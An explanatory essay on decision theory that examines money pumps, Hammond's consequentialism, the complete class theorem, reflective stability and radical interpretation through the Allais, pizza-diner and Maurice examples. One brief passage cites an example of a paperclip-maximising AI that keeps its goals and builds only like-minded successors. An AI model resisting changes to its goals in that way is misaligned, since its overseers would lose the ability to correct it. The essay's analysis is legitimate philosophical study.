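Decision theorists call Frieda's choice sophisticated. A sophisticated agent predicts what it will prefer at each later stage, then chooses the best prospect it can still expect to reach. In 1988 the economist Peter Hammond combined sophistication with a requirement he called consequentialism. He thought that an agent that cares only about consequences should choose the same thing whether it decides step by step or settles on a whole plan at the start, because the available consequences are the same. With some technical assumptions, the two requirements together imply that the agent maximises expected utility, but Frieda violates Hammond's consequentialism.

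### Which of Frieda's attitudes count as her ends?

Thoma asks why someone like Frieda should accept both requirements. Instrumental rationality is about taking good means to one's ends, so we have to know which of Frieda's attitudes set her ends. Thoma considers three answers.

On the standard called open prospects, Frieda's preferences among the prospects still available set her ends at any moment. This supports sophistication, because when Frieda takes the certain million, she gets the prospect she likes best of those left. She still prefers C to D, but neither lottery is available any longer, and choosing so as to have faced C would only serve an end she had earlier.

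On the standard of initial prospects, Frieda's preferences among the prospects available at the start still determine her ends after part of the draw is over. This supports Hammond's consequentialism but not sophistication, because Frieda should take the gamble in the second problem by that standard. Many people would find it strange to care about past risks, but Machina seems to have disagreed. He wrote that, for people like Frieda, a risk they have borne is "gone in the sense of having been consumed", and does not become irrelevant.

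Each standard supports one of Hammond's requirements, and Frieda can satisfy either one. Gustafsson asks why we can't adopt both standards. He says that if Frieda's preferences force her to violate one of them, that shows she is irrational, which is what the argument was meant to prove. The two standards never conflict for someone who maximises expected utility.

Thoma answers that if both sets of preferences express Frieda's ends, she has two conflicting ends, and instrumental rationality requires her to find a compromise. Someone who wants to live both by the sea and near their inland parents is in a similar position. Their life would be easier if they stopped wanting one of these, but instrumental rationality doesn't require ends that are easy to satisfy together. Gustafsson's reply works only if Frieda must fully meet each standard. If the standards only describe what she wants, their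 conflict may be unfortunate without being a mistake.

### Paying to tie her hands

Thoma finds a different argument more convincing. Suppose that before the draw in the second problem, Frieda can pay $100 to bind herself to lottery C. She knows she will otherwise choose the certain million if she gets the chance, and so end up with D. If she prefers C to D strongly enough, she pays. But she could have had C and kept her $100 by taking the gamble when the chance came.

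| | Tickets 1–89 | Tickets 90–99 | Ticket 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay, and be bound to C | −$100 | $5 million − $100 | −$100 |
| Don't pay, then take the gamble | $0 | $5 million | $0 |

Frieda has chosen a course of action that leaves her $100 worse off whichever ticket wins. This is a more serious complaint than Hammond's, because it relies on her liking money and not on how she ranks whole lotteries.

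Gustafsson has a version that works against everyone who chooses B and C, whatever they would do at Frieda's later stage. A fair coin decides which lottery you hold, D for heads and A for tails. After the toss, a dealer will let you swap D for C, or A for B, for $2. You prefer C to D and B to A, so you would pay either way. Before the toss, the dealer offers to leave if you pay him $1.

You would accept because the swaps would leave you $2 poorer with the same chances as the original gamble: a 5% chance of $5 million, a 50% chance of $1 million and a 45% chance of nothing. So you pay the dealer $1 to stop him making offers that you would take. You could have kept the original gamble for free by refusing every offer.

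This money pump assumes only that the same chances of the same prizes are worse with a fee, which even a very cautious person can accept. The comparison between the two gambles doesn't rely on independence.

### Thoma's dilemma

Thoma argues that whether Frieda has reason to object to losing the $100 depends on whether she values prospects for their own sake or only as a means to outcomes she likes.

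Suppose first that these preferences are among the agent's ends. Then we can't criticise her for paying, because she got the best prospect she could expect, given what she would do later. We can't even insist that she avoid options that are worse in every state. Somebody might want security so much that they prefer a guaranteed prize to an uncertain one that would be larger whatever happened. Thoma also imagines tossing a coin to decide which of two friends gets some candy. You could add free extra candy if the friend on your left wins. You might refuse because it would make the two friends' prospects unequal, although refusing makes no outcome better for either of them. If wants like these are among a person's ends, they aren't instrumentally irrational, however much money they cost.

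Now suppose that only outcomes count, a standard Thoma calls "outcomes only". Frieda's loss is then a real failure by her own standards, because she cares only about money and has needlessly lost some. But her preference for the certain million over the gamble is then also a view about how to pursue money, not an end, and often more than one such view is reasonable. Thoma's example is the Cookie Monster, who wants only cookies and likes them all equally. He can keep 40 cookies or toss a coin for 100. Neither choice clearly serves his love of cookies better, so he may do either. Giving up 99 cookies for the same coin toss might be too reckless, but many less extreme choices are reasonable.

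Frieda has the same freedom. She can decline to pay the $100 and then take the gamble, even though she would by then prefer the certain million. Or she can decline to pay, even though at the start she would prefer to pay, and then take the certain million. Either way, she avoids the sure loss and can keep her preferences.

Teddy Seidenfeld, another critic of Hammond's argument, defended people like Frieda differently. He argued that the better course isn't really available to her, because she knows she won't take the gamble when the time comes. Thoma replies that it is unavailable only because Frieda insists on following her preference at each stage. If her ends depend only on outcomes, nothing requires her to do that.

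Frieda wants more money rather than less throughout, so her situation differs from ordinary temptation. A man who plans to stay sober but wants a drink by evening has changed his mind about which outcome is better, and keeping to his plan would mean acting against what he now wants.

### Can it be rational to choose against a preference?

Thoma's second way out works only if Frieda can override a preference without making another mistake. The philosopher Edward McClennen described one form of this, which he called resolute choice. A resolute agent adopts the plan it likes best at the start and carries it out, even if it would choose differently without the plan. Gustafsson examines six accounts of how this might work and rejects them all as answers to money pumps. The last is the policy that resembles Thornley's rule.

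On the simplest account, the agent prefers to abandon the plan but follows it anyway. Gustafsson thinks this is irrational, because a person's preferences should already reflect everything they care about. Frieda may have had a good reason to plan on the gamble, but when she has to choose, she prefers the certain million, all things considered, and the plan no longer serves her ends.

Other accounts avoid this conflict by changing the agent. If adopting a plan changes Frieda's preferences, she escapes the loss only by giving up the preferences she was trying to keep. If adopting a plan makes her unable to depart from it, she has a free way to bind herself, which the original problem didn't include. The dealer could also charge her for binding herself.

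On the two remaining accounts, the agent cares about keeping to its plans, either as a second-order preference or as part of what it wants from an outcome. Gustafsson replies that such a second-order preference should already be included in the agent's overall preferences. He also thinks it is irrational to care about a plan for its own sake once the reasons for adopting it have gone. Machina had offered an example of someone who sensibly takes the past into account. A mother has one treat and two children, and no preference about which child gets it. She tosses a coin, her daughter wins, and the mother now prefers to give the treat to her. Gustafsson answers that the mother cares about fairness, and that giving the treat to the winner of a fair toss is a different outcome from giving it to the loser.

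Gustafsson's case against the simplest account begs the question against Thoma, because it assumes that a preference between prospects expresses what the agent cares about, so that overriding it defeats one of the agent's ends. If that assumption is right, prospects are among Frieda's ends, and it is hard to say what was wrong with her paying $100 for the prospect she wanted. If it is wrong, she can override the preference without giving up anything she cares about. Gustafsson would answer that he is criticising Frieda's preferences and not her payment, because it is irrational to knowingly pay for what you could keep for free. But if she values prospects for their own sake, her ends alone don't give her a reason to accept that principle.

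Still, Thoma's way out may be uncomfortable for Frieda. She would have to turn down a guaranteed million dollars that she would rather have, and remind herself that her preference is only one reasonable view about risk. In Gustafsson's coin-toss scheme, she can keep all her money only by refusing to pay at the start and later refusing a swap she prefers. If Thornley's argument is sound, people with gaps in their preferences never have to act against their preferences like this.

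### A test case who wants only money

These arguments also have to assume that the same outcome can occur at different points in a series of choices. The blog post *Is there a dynamic argument for expected utility maximisation?* questions this assumption because an outcome is supposed to include everything the agent cares about. If someone cares how they got their money, a million won after refusing a gamble may be a different outcome from a million won with no choice to make. Some of the series of choices the arguments need might then be impossible.

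The post suggests a repair, which is to test decision rules on an imaginary agent who cares only about having as much money as possible. If a rule leads this agent into avoidable losses, it is a bad rule for pursuing money. Assuming that one general rule connects beliefs, desires and choices for everybody, it can't be the right rule for other people either. Philosophers already use agents like this to test general rules in other decision problems. Expected utility might then be the simplest rule that passes the test.

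But Frieda already wants only money. If she follows her preferences at every stage, she loses $100, so the rule "always follow your risk-averse preferences" fails the test. A rule that lets her keep those preferences but override them when following them would cost her money in every state doesn't fail in the same way. The repaired argument would have to exclude that rule too, and Frieda is unlikely to care much that the rule is more complicated than expected utility maximisation. She might also doubt that someone who cares about fairness or security should follow the same rule as someone who cares only about money.

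### What Frieda would give up

To satisfy independence, Frieda would have to change one of her two choices. She could give up a certain million for lottery A, which has a 1% chance of paying nothing, or she could take D and give up her chance at five million. Wanting to avoid the $100 fee gives her no reason to change one choice rather than the other, since an agent with either pair of separable preferences would have no reason to pay it.

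Frieda has a reason not to pay, at least if money is all she wants, and she can recognise it without caring about independence. Thoma accepts that adopting separable preferences is one good way to act on that reason, and that for some people, given their desires, it may be the only sensible way. Someone who often faced choices like these and could never refuse what she preferred might well decide to change her attitude to risk. Frieda, who may never be offered a way to bind herself to a lottery, could just as reasonably keep her attitude to risk and remember not to pay.

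## Is there an argument that does not rely on exploiting the agent?

Frieda may never meet anyone selling lotteries, and the pizza diner may never meet the waiter with his plan. Both could ask what such offers have to do with the choices they face. Demski came to share this doubt. In 2017 he had derived most of expected utility theory from a hypothetical game with a bookie, but in *Complete Class* (2018) he called the reliance on such games a serious flaw. He wrote that there is "no pure consequentialist reason" to make real decisions fit with thought experiments.

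He still thought the older arguments had practical uses. Someone who keeps switching between strawberry, chocolate and vanilla will never get any ice cream. But the money pump argument assumes that this person won't notice, because it doesn't let what they lose by dithering influence their choice. It also treats a preference as a willingness to pay, just as the Dutch book argument treats a belief as a willingness to bet, and real decisions may involve neither payments nor bets.

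Demski said his view had much in common with Charles Manski's paper "Actualist Rationality". Manski, an economist, argues that people who have to act want to choose reasonably from the options they actually have, and needn't care whether their choice is consistent with what they would have done with other options. Manski also dismissed the complete class theorem, a result from statistics, as another bad argument for expected utility, but Demski thought the theorem came close to meeting Manski's demands.

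### Policies and states

The statistician Abraham Wald proved the first results of this kind around the mid-twentieth century. They concern policies, which are rules for what to do given what you observe.

Suppose the stallholder must choose between her two orders, umbrellas and ice cream. Each still costs $55 and brings in $100 only in the right weather. She can consult a forecast that is right 80% of the time, rain or shine. Her average profit from each policy depends on the weather:

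| Policy | Rain | Dry |
|---|---|---|
| Always order umbrellas | $45 | −$55 |
| Always order ice cream | −$55 | $45 |
| Follow the forecast | $25 | $25 |
| Do the opposite of the forecast | −$35 | −$35 |

If it rains, for example, following the forecast earns 0.8 × 45 − 0.2 × 55 = 25 dollars on average. The table doesn't use any probability of rain. Statisticians usually count losses instead of profits, and call a policy's average loss in a given state its risk in that state.

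One policy dominates another if it does at least as well in every state and better in at least one. A policy is admissible if no available policy dominates it. Doing the opposite of the forecast is inadmissible because following the forecast is better in any weather. The other three policies are admissible.

Rougier (2015), in *Statistical Decision Theory*, states the theorem for problems with finitely many states and actions. A policy is admissible if and only if it maximises expected utility for some prior that gives every state a positive probability. A prior is a set of credences that an agent has before seeing the evidence, in this case the forecast. If the stallholder's prior credence in rain is p, the expected profits are:

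Umbrellas: 100p − 55

Ice cream: 45 − 100p

Follow the forecast: 25

Always ordering umbrellas is best if p is at least 0.8, and always ordering ice cream is best if p is at most 0.2. In between, she should follow the forecast. No value of p makes it best to do the opposite of what the forecast suggests.

### Two worlds and a coin

Demski explains the proof with an example in which an agent doesn't know which of two worlds it is in, and its options have these utilities:

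| Action | First world | Second world |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 2 |
| B | 1 | 10 |
| C | 10 | 1 |

Suppose the agent is inclined to choose A. No prior makes A the best choice. If the agent's credence in the first world is p, B has an expected utility of 10 − 9p and C has 1 + 9p, and at least one of these is always 5.5 or more. Yet neither B nor C dominates A, since each is worse than A in one of the worlds.

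The agent can do better by tossing a fair coin to choose between B and C:

First world: 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 10 = 5.5

Second world: 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 1 = 5.5

This beats 2 in both worlds. The coin doesn't have to be fair, because any chance of C between one in nine and eight in nine works.

The general proof uses the same idea.

1. Draw each policy as a point on a graph, with its utility in the first world on the horizontal axis and its utility in the second world on the vertical axis.
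2. By randomising, the agent can reach any point on the straight line between two policies. The points it can reach therefore form a convex shape, which means a shape with no dents or holes.
3. Choose an admissible policy. Any point above it or to its right that is no worse in the other world would be an improvement, so the agent can't reach any of these points. They form a convex region of their own.
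4. A straight line can always separate two convex regions that don't overlap. With more than two worlds, the line becomes a flat surface called a hyperplane.
5. The slope of the line gives a weight for each world. Scaled to add up to 1, the weights are a prior, and no reachable policy has a higher weighted average than the admissible one.

In Demski's example, the line runs through B and C. Moving along it trades one unit of utility in one world for one unit in the other, so the two worlds have equal weights and each has a prior of 0.5.

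The proof in the other direction is shorter. If a policy maximises expected utility for a prior that gives every world some weight, no policy can dominate it, because a dominating policy would have higher expected utility under that prior.

The result is weaker for infinite problems. One of Demski's readers imagined a game in which you announce a probability that a coin will land heads, and your penalty grows with the square of your error. Always announcing 0 is admissible, because any other answer does worse with a coin that always lands tails. But under any prior that gives heads some chance, a higher answer has greater expected utility. Demski corrected his statement of the theorem in response. *Bayes with No Shame* (2026) gives a version that allows for such cases. Under certain technical conditions, every admissible policy either maximises expected utility for some prior, which may give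 some states no weight, or is a limit of policies that do.

### Helping the agent

Demski also hoped that good arguments for rationality might be useful in teaching it. The theorem interested him for this purpose because it can be used to show an agent its irrationality by helping the agent, whereas Dutch books and money pumps do so by exploiting it. Whoever suggests the coin toss has nothing to gain from it. The argument concerns a single decision that the agent actually faces and measures the improvement in the agent's own utilities, so an agent can't dismiss it by saying that it doesn't care about money.

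The agent also learns what to do instead, whereas the pizza diner couldn't tell from losing a penny which ranking to adopt. The agent was about to choose A, and now it knows that tossing the coin is better in both worlds. It can see why it should toss the coin without wanting to be coherent, or even knowing what coherence is.

Someone who learns that their policy is inadmissible knows that a better one exists, but may not know which. Rougier points out that an admissible policy need not be better than the inadmissible one it replaces. B is admissible and A isn't, but an agent that switched from A to B would be worse off in the first world. Rougier thinks it isn't wrong to keep using an inadmissible policy until they find a better one, though it would be better to use an admissible one.

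Statisticians use dominated policies even when they know of a better one. Maximum likelihood estimates an unknown quantity by choosing the value that would make the data most probable. Stein's paradox is that, in some standard problems and by a common measure of error, another method dominates it. The discovery caused consternation, but maximum likelihood is still the most widely used estimator in applied statistics. A statistician might reasonably prefer it because it is easier to use. Rougier notes that the case against dominated policies assumes everything else is equal, including the effort each policy takes.

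### Is the coin toss really better?

An agent that tosses the coin gets either 1 or 10, never the average of 5.5, and 1 is less than the 2 it could have had for certain. The coin toss beats A in both worlds only if the agent values a gamble at its average utility.

An agent with Buchak's risk-weighted preferences values the toss differently. With r(p) = p², it values the toss in each world at 1 + 0.25 × 9 = 3.25 and still prefers it to A. With the more cautious r(p) = p⁴, it values the toss at about 1.56 and prefers A. Thoma's distinction in *Instrumental Rationality Without Separability* applies here as well. If this agent values security for its own sake, the offer of a coin toss doesn't help it. If it cares only about outcomes, its caution is one reasonable way of pursuing them, and the theorem has not yet given it a reason to be less cautious.

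Demski admits that random policies are central to the argument. He first justifies the averages by applying von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem within each world, but this assumes their axioms, including independence. He then sketches a way to avoid this assumption by counting the result of the coin toss as part of the world. Each of the two original worlds then comes with either heads or tails, which gives four states. But the toss yields only 1 in two of these states, while A yields 2 in all four, so the toss no longer dominates A.

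Demski recovers the averages using a theorem by Marcus Pivato about separable preferences. Frieda's preferences aren't separable, so she could object that the repaired argument assumes what she denies.

The theorem also assumes that the agent already has utilities within each world. It can't help the pizza diner sort out their tastes, because no utilities can represent their circular preferences. In *There are no coherence theorems*, Thornley says we lack a proof that agents must maximise expected utility or else pursue dominated strategies. The theorem comes closer than most results to providing one, but it applies only to agents whose preferences are already orderly in every state.

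### Acting as if you had a prior

Suppose the stallholder orders according to the forecast. Her credence in rain might be 0.3 or 0.7, or she might have no credence in rain at all and simply trust the forecaster. She might also be a pessimist who chooses the policy with the best worst case, which is again to follow the forecast and yields an average profit of $25 in any weather. She meets the theorem's standard in every case, because it applies only to her policy. The lecture slides *Statistical Decision Theory* make the same point about pessimistic policies in general, saying that one can justify them afterwards with whatever prior makes the problem hardest.

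She could even keep her incoherent credences of 0.6 in rain and 0.6 in dry weather. If she weights her profits in each state by 0.6, the totals are 30 for following the forecast, −6 for always ordering umbrellas or always ordering ice cream, and −42 for acting against the forecast. Someone with credences of 0.5 and 0.5 would rank these policies the same way. If she could also place both orders or neither, the theorem would rule out placing both, but it still wouldn't rule out her credences.

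One of Demski's readers objected that the theorem lets us rationalise a choice as the product of a prior, but doesn't show that anyone should use a prior to make choices. Demski basically agreed, and his extension of the theorem supports the objection. If we replace the worlds with people, the same proof shows that any collective decision that couldn't be better for someone without being worse for someone else maximises a weighted sum of their utilities. This is close to a theorem of the economist John Harsanyi's. Nobody would interpret those weights as the probability of being a particular person just because the proof produces them. So someone who wants to call the weights on rain and dry weather credences needs a further argument.

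The theorem also rules out fewer policies than it appears to. The forecast's 80% accuracy is itself a probability, and an argument for using probabilities shouldn't assume any. Demski removes this assumption by making the forecast part of the state. The stallholder now has four states, and in two of them the forecast is wrong. Doing the opposite of the forecast makes $45 in those two, and no other policy does as well in both. So the policy that looked foolish is admissible, and it fits a prior on which forecasters are likely to be wrong. The forecaster's record gives the stallholder good reason not to hold that prior, but the theorem does not.

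The theorem demands more when a policy covers several possible choices. Take an agent that judges every option by its worst world. It prefers the coin toss to B, and still would if somebody added 0.1 to B in both worlds. The same is true of C. Suppose it is equally likely to have to choose between the toss and the improved B, or between the toss and the improved C. If it always takes the toss, it averages 5.5 in each world. If it always takes the improved action, it averages

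0.5 × 1.1 + 0.5 × 10.1 = 5.6

in each world. This agent can see the improvement if it plans ahead, but it then has to turn down a toss that it would prefer at the time. Frieda faced the same difficulty, and could avoid her loss in the same way without changing her attitude to risk.

### Choosing a successor

The essay *Reflectively stable consequentialists are expected utility maximisers* (April 2026) tries to avoid assuming utilities at the start. Its author objects that the complete class theorem begins with an agent that already has a utility function and wants more utility. The new theorem assumes only that the agent makes choices and that those choices meet two conditions.

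The first condition is consequentialism, in an unusually weak sense. The agent faces a scenario, which is an ordered list of lotteries, one for each action it could take. There are finitely many possible outcomes, and every scenario has the same number of actions. The agent picks an action, perhaps at random, and is a consequentialist if the probability that it picks each action depends only on the list. An agent that always takes the first action qualifies, and so does one that assigns numbers to outcomes and picks the action whose average is closest to 12.

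The second condition is reflective stability. For example, the retiring leader of an organisation has to appoint a successor, who will face one of several scenarios. The leader knows only how likely each scenario is. Some candidates might, in every scenario, produce the same chances of each outcome as the leader would. The leader is reflectively stable if, whenever there is such a candidate, the leader's choice leads to the same overall chances as appointing that candidate would.

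The two conditions are powerful together because each candidate is a lottery from the leader's point of view, so choosing a successor is also a scenario. Suppose the pizza diner has to appoint someone to choose dinner on two occasions. Each time, there are two candidates and two equally likely menus.

| | Menus | Candidate like the diner | Other candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| First occasion | Onion or pineapple; pineapple or mushroom | 50% onion, 50% pineapple | 50% pineapple, 50% mushroom |
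| Second occasion | Mushroom or onion; pineapple only | 50% mushroom, 50% pineapple | 50% onion, 50% pineapple |

A reflectively stable diner must choose the lottery between onion and pineapple over the one between mushroom and pineapple on the first occasion, and do the reverse on the second. But if the lotteries are in the same order both times, the two lists are identical, and a consequentialist has to treat them identically. So the diner can't satisfy both conditions.

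The proof generalises this conflict. Whenever an agent picks one lottery over another, it rejects a change in the probabilities of the outcomes, such as moving some probability from onion to pineapple. A reflectively stable consequentialist can never reject a change in one scenario and the opposite change in another, because someone could then construct two appointments like the diner's. A second step shows that the agent could also reject any mixture of two rejected changes. The rejected changes therefore form a convex set that doesn't overlap with the set of their opposites, so a hyperplane separates the two sets. A vector at right angles to the hyperplane has one number for each outcome. These numbers work as utilities, and the agent always picks the lottery with the highest average utility.

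Some rejected changes may lie exactly on the hyperplane, so the two lotteries have the same expected utility. The author repeats the argument for these cases to get a second arrow that breaks the ties, then a third if necessary. The total number of arrows is at most one fewer than the number of outcomes. In this theorem, an expected utility maximiser is an agent that follows these arrows in order. The author also proves the converse, that every such agent is reflectively stable.

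This definition is stricter than usual in that an agent that settles ties by taking whichever option comes first on the list doesn't count as a maximiser, though most theorists would call it one. It is looser in that an agent could use the first arrow for staying alive and the second for money, and so refuse any risk of death, however small, for ten dollars. Unlike von Neumann and Morgenstern's continuity axiom, this theorem doesn't exclude that agent.

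The first condition also excludes more than its examples suggest. The owner of the Fabergé egg avoided a loss by remembering what she had already turned down, so her choice depends on more than the current list. Frieda's does too if she sticks to a plan after part of the draw is over. Neither is a consequentialist in the theorem's sense, so the theorem does not apply to them.

### What counts as an outcome

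A reader of the essay objected that the first condition is either trivial or false, depending on what "outcome" means. If an outcome includes the action that led to it, as in Jeffrey's theory, any preference about actions is also a preference about outcomes, and the condition hardly restricts anyone. If an outcome includes only what follows from the action, many people violate the condition, such as someone who wants to climb a mountain for the sake of climbing it.

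The author replied that the theorem needs outcomes that could in principle follow any action. If "climb the mountain" is an action and "not having climbed it, in sunshine" is an outcome, there would have to be a scenario in which climbing the mountain is certain to result in not having climbed it, which is impossible. The author suggested treating actions as more like signals to the muscles, and climbing a mountain as a result of many such signals. The reader answered that people can also care about moving their muscles. A passenger may simply want to stretch their legs after hours on a plane.

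The author conceded that people can probably reasonably care about their actions directly and count them as part of the outcome, but the theorem doesn't hold if they do. The same problem arises with the mother in Machina's example, who tossed a coin to decide which child would get a treat. Verbeek, in *Consequentialism, rationality and the relevant description of outcomes*, discusses whether choices like hers can be defended by describing the outcomes differently. One could say that she wants the treat to go to the winner of a fair toss. That makes sense of her choice, but no action can give the treat to the winner of a toss that hasn't happened. So a person with ordinary concerns about fairness can avoid the charge of inconsistency only by describing outcomes in a way the theorem doesn't allow.

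### Does the agent want a successor like itself?

Some agents have an obvious reason to want successors like themselves. Arbital's *Consequentialist preferences are reflectively stable by default* gives the example of an AI that wants as many paperclips as possible. If it changed itself to want something else, there would be fewer paperclips, so by its present standards the change would be a mistake. It has the same reason to build only successors that want paperclips. It can recognise this reason without valuing consistency or its own character.

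But this agent already maximises something. The theorem is meant to apply to agents that don't, and they may have no such reason. Consider a satisficer, which accepts any option that is good enough, and suppose it is content with any plan that it expects to produce at least a hundred paperclips. It would approve of a successor that was also a satisficer and that it expected to make 120, but it would also approve of a maximiser that it expected to make a million. If it appointed the maximiser, its way of choosing would end, but it wouldn't have failed by its own standard. To insist on another satisficer, it would need an extra preference about how its successor makes decisions.

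Frieda would prefer a successor whose preferences differ from her own. Suppose there is an 89% chance that her successor will have nothing to decide and will win nothing. Otherwise, the successor must choose between a certain million and a 10/11 chance of five million. A successor like Frieda would take the million, so appointing one amounts to choosing lottery D. A bolder successor would gamble, so appointing one amounts to choosing lottery C. Frieda prefers C to D, so she appoints the bolder one.

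This makes her reflectively unstable, but she gets the lottery she prefers and loses nothing. When she paid $100 to bind herself to C, she could regret the fee, but here there is no fee. Her "instability" is a sensible way to get what she wants, so she could fairly ask why she should have chosen a successor who would turn down the gamble.

The second condition therefore describes something that an agent that maximises expected utility already wants as a means to its ends. But for Frieda or the satisficer, it requires the agent's choices to agree with its choice of who should make them. That is a kind of coherence, so an agent that doesn't already care about coherence needs some other reason to accept the condition.

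Frieda might still learn something from her choice of successor. If she would rather have someone bolder in her place, she may wonder whether she stands by her own caution when the moment comes. Perhaps she takes the certain million only because losing it would be embarrassing, and would be glad to be rid of that feeling. But she might decide that the gamble is easier to accept when somebody else has to take it, and change her mind about C. Her discovery gives her a reason to reconsider both preferences, but not a reason to change one rather than the other.

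The essay's author admits that these appointments are as rare as money pumps, but hopes that thinking has a similar structure. A person who makes a plan today, before knowing what tomorrow will bring, is in a sense choosing who will act tomorrow. The author lists several ways the comparison fails. People don't receive ready-made lotteries to choose from, they can have preferences about their thoughts, and thinking often changes how well they can predict what will happen.

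Even if the comparison holds, the theorem requires an agent to be stable in every possible appointment, including ones it will never have to make. The diner's contradiction arises only when there are two appointments with carefully matched menus. A diner who has to make only one of them can appoint the candidate who shares their tastes and enjoy the pizza. Demski objected to his game with the bookie on the grounds that an agent has no practical reason to arrange its real decisions around imaginary ones, and the diner could object to the second dinner on the same grounds.

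## Is coherence part of having preferences at all?

The arguments so far all depend on incoherence getting in the way of something the agent cares about, such as a penny or a better average result. Some philosophers think coherence needs no such support, because a creature whose attitudes didn't largely fit together wouldn't have beliefs and preferences at all. They would say that preferences largely cohere by definition, just as bachelors are unmarried by definition.

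### Making sense of a stranger

The idea comes from thinking about how we work out what other people believe and want. Suppose a man picks up an umbrella as he leaves the house. Most observers would conclude that he expects rain and wants to stay dry. But he might want to get wet and believe that carrying an umbrella causes rain. His behaviour fits both explanations, so an observer needs some assumption about how beliefs and desires lead to actions.

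In 1973 the philosopher Donald Davidson used the term "radical interpretation" for working out a speaker's beliefs, desires and meanings from behaviour. He thought that interpreters must follow certain rules, including one about how beliefs and desires relate to actions. In 1974 David Lewis used expected utility theory to make that rule explicit. His Rationalization Principle is that rational agents do what maximises expected utility, given their beliefs and desires. Buchak notes that Lewis thought the principle was almost true by definition.

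If the principle holds by definition, anyone who doesn't fit it is unintelligible. But ordinary people are intelligible even though they seem to violate expected utility theory, as many do in the Allais case.

One view is that incoherent preferences are impossible, and that whenever we think we have found some, we have misdescribed them. Buchak prefers something like a weaker claim, that only wholesale incoherence is impossible. Her example is a woman who usually gets up at seven to go for a run but occasionally sleeps through her alarm. We would say that she prefers to exercise in the morning but sometimes fails to act on that preference. Buchak suggests that an interpreter should find the coherent set of preferences closest to the person's actual ones, and infer beliefs and desires from that set. A person becomes unintelligible only if no coherent set is close.

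The weaker claim is much easier to believe, but it gives the pizza diner little reason to give up their circular preferences about toppings. The diner also prefers any slice to an empty plate, and more money to less, so an interpreter would have no trouble understanding them.

The interpreter also wouldn't know which of the three circular preferences to change. Reversing any one of them produces a consistent ranking, so three coherent rankings are equally close to the diner's actual preferences. Buchak allows other measures of closeness, such as how well a coherent set preserves the values a person would endorse when thinking clearly. That might single out one ranking if the diner had a deeper view about toppings, but they may not have one.

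### A rule that nobody can break

If the stronger claim is true and nobody can have incoherent preferences, then "have coherent preferences" is useless as advice, because nobody could fail to follow it. Meacham and Weisberg raised a similar problem for defining credences and utilities as whatever makes an agent an expected utility maximiser. If a philosopher told the diner that their attitudes to onion, pineapple and mushroom shouldn't be called preferences, the diner could agree to call them something else and would still be inclined to make the same swaps.

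If the weaker claim is true, the diner can break the rule in their preferences about toppings while following it nearly everywhere else. Having to follow it most of the time doesn't explain what is wrong with breaking it for toppings. Similarly, most of a person's sentences have to be grammatical for anyone to understand them, but that doesn't give the person a reason to correct every slip.

Buchak has a suggestion that might avoid this dilemma. She thinks acting consists in aiming to take the means to one's ends, whether or not one succeeds. The aim doesn't have to be conscious. On this view, people who fail to take the means to their ends have fallen short of their own aim, and they could recognise this as a failure. This account would apply to everyone who acts, including people who don't care about money.

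It is difficult to get from this aim to the axioms. Buchak herself calls it a substantive question what taking the means to your ends requires when you don't know how things will turn out. Frieda, who prefers the certain million in one Allais choice and the gamble in the other, wants money and tries to get it. She could accept that acting involves aiming at her ends but deny that it involves aiming to maximise expected utility. The diner could instead reply that they have no end that a consistent ranking of toppings would serve.

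### Maurice's holidays

Anyone who thinks incoherent preferences are impossible must explain away the apparent examples. The usual method is to describe the options more carefully, as with John Broome's Maurice. Rome bores him and mountains frighten him, but he would rather climb than stay at home like a coward:

home ≻ Rome ≻ mountaineering ≻ home.

Staying at home is cowardly only if he could have climbed, and Mamou (2018), in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*, writes out the ranking with his two ways of staying at home kept apart:

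home (Rome on offer) ≻ Rome ≻ mountaineering ≻ home (mountaineering on offer).

Utilities of 3, 2, 1 and 0 would fit this ranking.

The new description also changes what a clever trader could do to Maurice. Suppose he has a mountaineering ticket, and a travel agent copies the waiter's plan. Maurice can pay a small fee to keep the ticket. If he refuses, the agent will offer to swap it for a week at home, and if he refuses that too, the agent will offer to swap it for a trip to Rome. If Maurice's preferences really were circular, he would pay, as the diner did, because he would expect to accept the week at home if he didn't, and he would rather climb.

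The Maurice who worries about cowardice wouldn't pay the fee. He knows he would take Rome at the last offer. Swapping a mountaineering ticket for a week at home would be cowardly, so he would refuse that swap and wait for Rome, which he likes better than the trip he started with.

The economist Amartya Sen described a similar case in 1993. A friend offers you two pieces of fruit and will keep the one you leave. You would take a big apple over an orange, and an orange over a small apple. But offered a big apple and a small one, you politely take the small one. Your choices go in a circle:

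big apple ≻ orange ≻ small apple ≻ big apple.

Yet nobody would think you were confused. You like big apples, and you don't like to be greedy.

Sen concluded that no set of choices is inconsistent in itself, because choices, unlike statements, can't contradict each other. To find something wrong with a pattern of choices, we have to refer to something outside them, such as what the person wants or which rules of politeness they follow. These wants and rules can still be the person's own, since a dislike of greed is as much a part of someone as a taste for apples.

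### Any behaviour at all

Once we allow different descriptions for Maurice, it is hard to say which other descriptions to rule out. Suppose we label each of the diner's slices with the slice it was offered against. Onion chosen over pineapple is then a different outcome from onion refused in favour of mushroom. The three choices now involve six outcomes, and none of them appears in more than one choice. If we give a utility of 1 to each accepted outcome and 0 to each refused one, the diner counts as a perfect maximiser, even though their choices are the same as before.

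The same method works for the Allais choices. It treats winning nothing after turning down a certain million as a different outcome from winning nothing when both options were long shots.

The AI researcher Rohin Shah gave the idea its most general form. For any agent whatsoever, define a utility function over complete histories of the world that gives 1 to the history in which the agent does exactly what it in fact does, and 0 to every other history. The agent then maximises utility perfectly. To cover what the agent would have done in other circumstances as well, we can assign utilities step by step:

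U(h, a) = 1 if the agent would do a after history h, and 0 otherwise.

Even a robot that twitches at random maximises a function of this kind. Shah was criticising the argument that a highly intelligent AI must pursue goals because it must maximise expected utility. If twitching counts as maximising utility, then maximising utility doesn't show that something has goals.

In economics, Zambrano (2005) had similarly shown that an analyst who sees only what a person does, and knows nothing about their payoffs or beliefs, can explain any sequence of actions as utility maximisation. The assumption that people maximise expected utility yields predictions only if the analyst knows something about the problem those people face.

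*Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, a reply to Shah, accepts that the argument is sound but argues that it misses an important connection. A description of something as a maximiser can be possible without being useful. To write down the robot's utility function, we would need to know every twitch in advance, so the function can't help us predict the next one. Maurice's dislike of cowardice, by contrast, lets us predict that he will happily stay at home if Rome is the only alternative, and that he might accept a frightening invitation to go sailing.

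Buchak has a related objection to distinguishing outcomes as finely as possible. If we did, we could no longer tell someone who makes a mistake from someone who wants something unusual. We also could not infer anything from what a person prefers in one situation about what they would prefer in a slightly different one.

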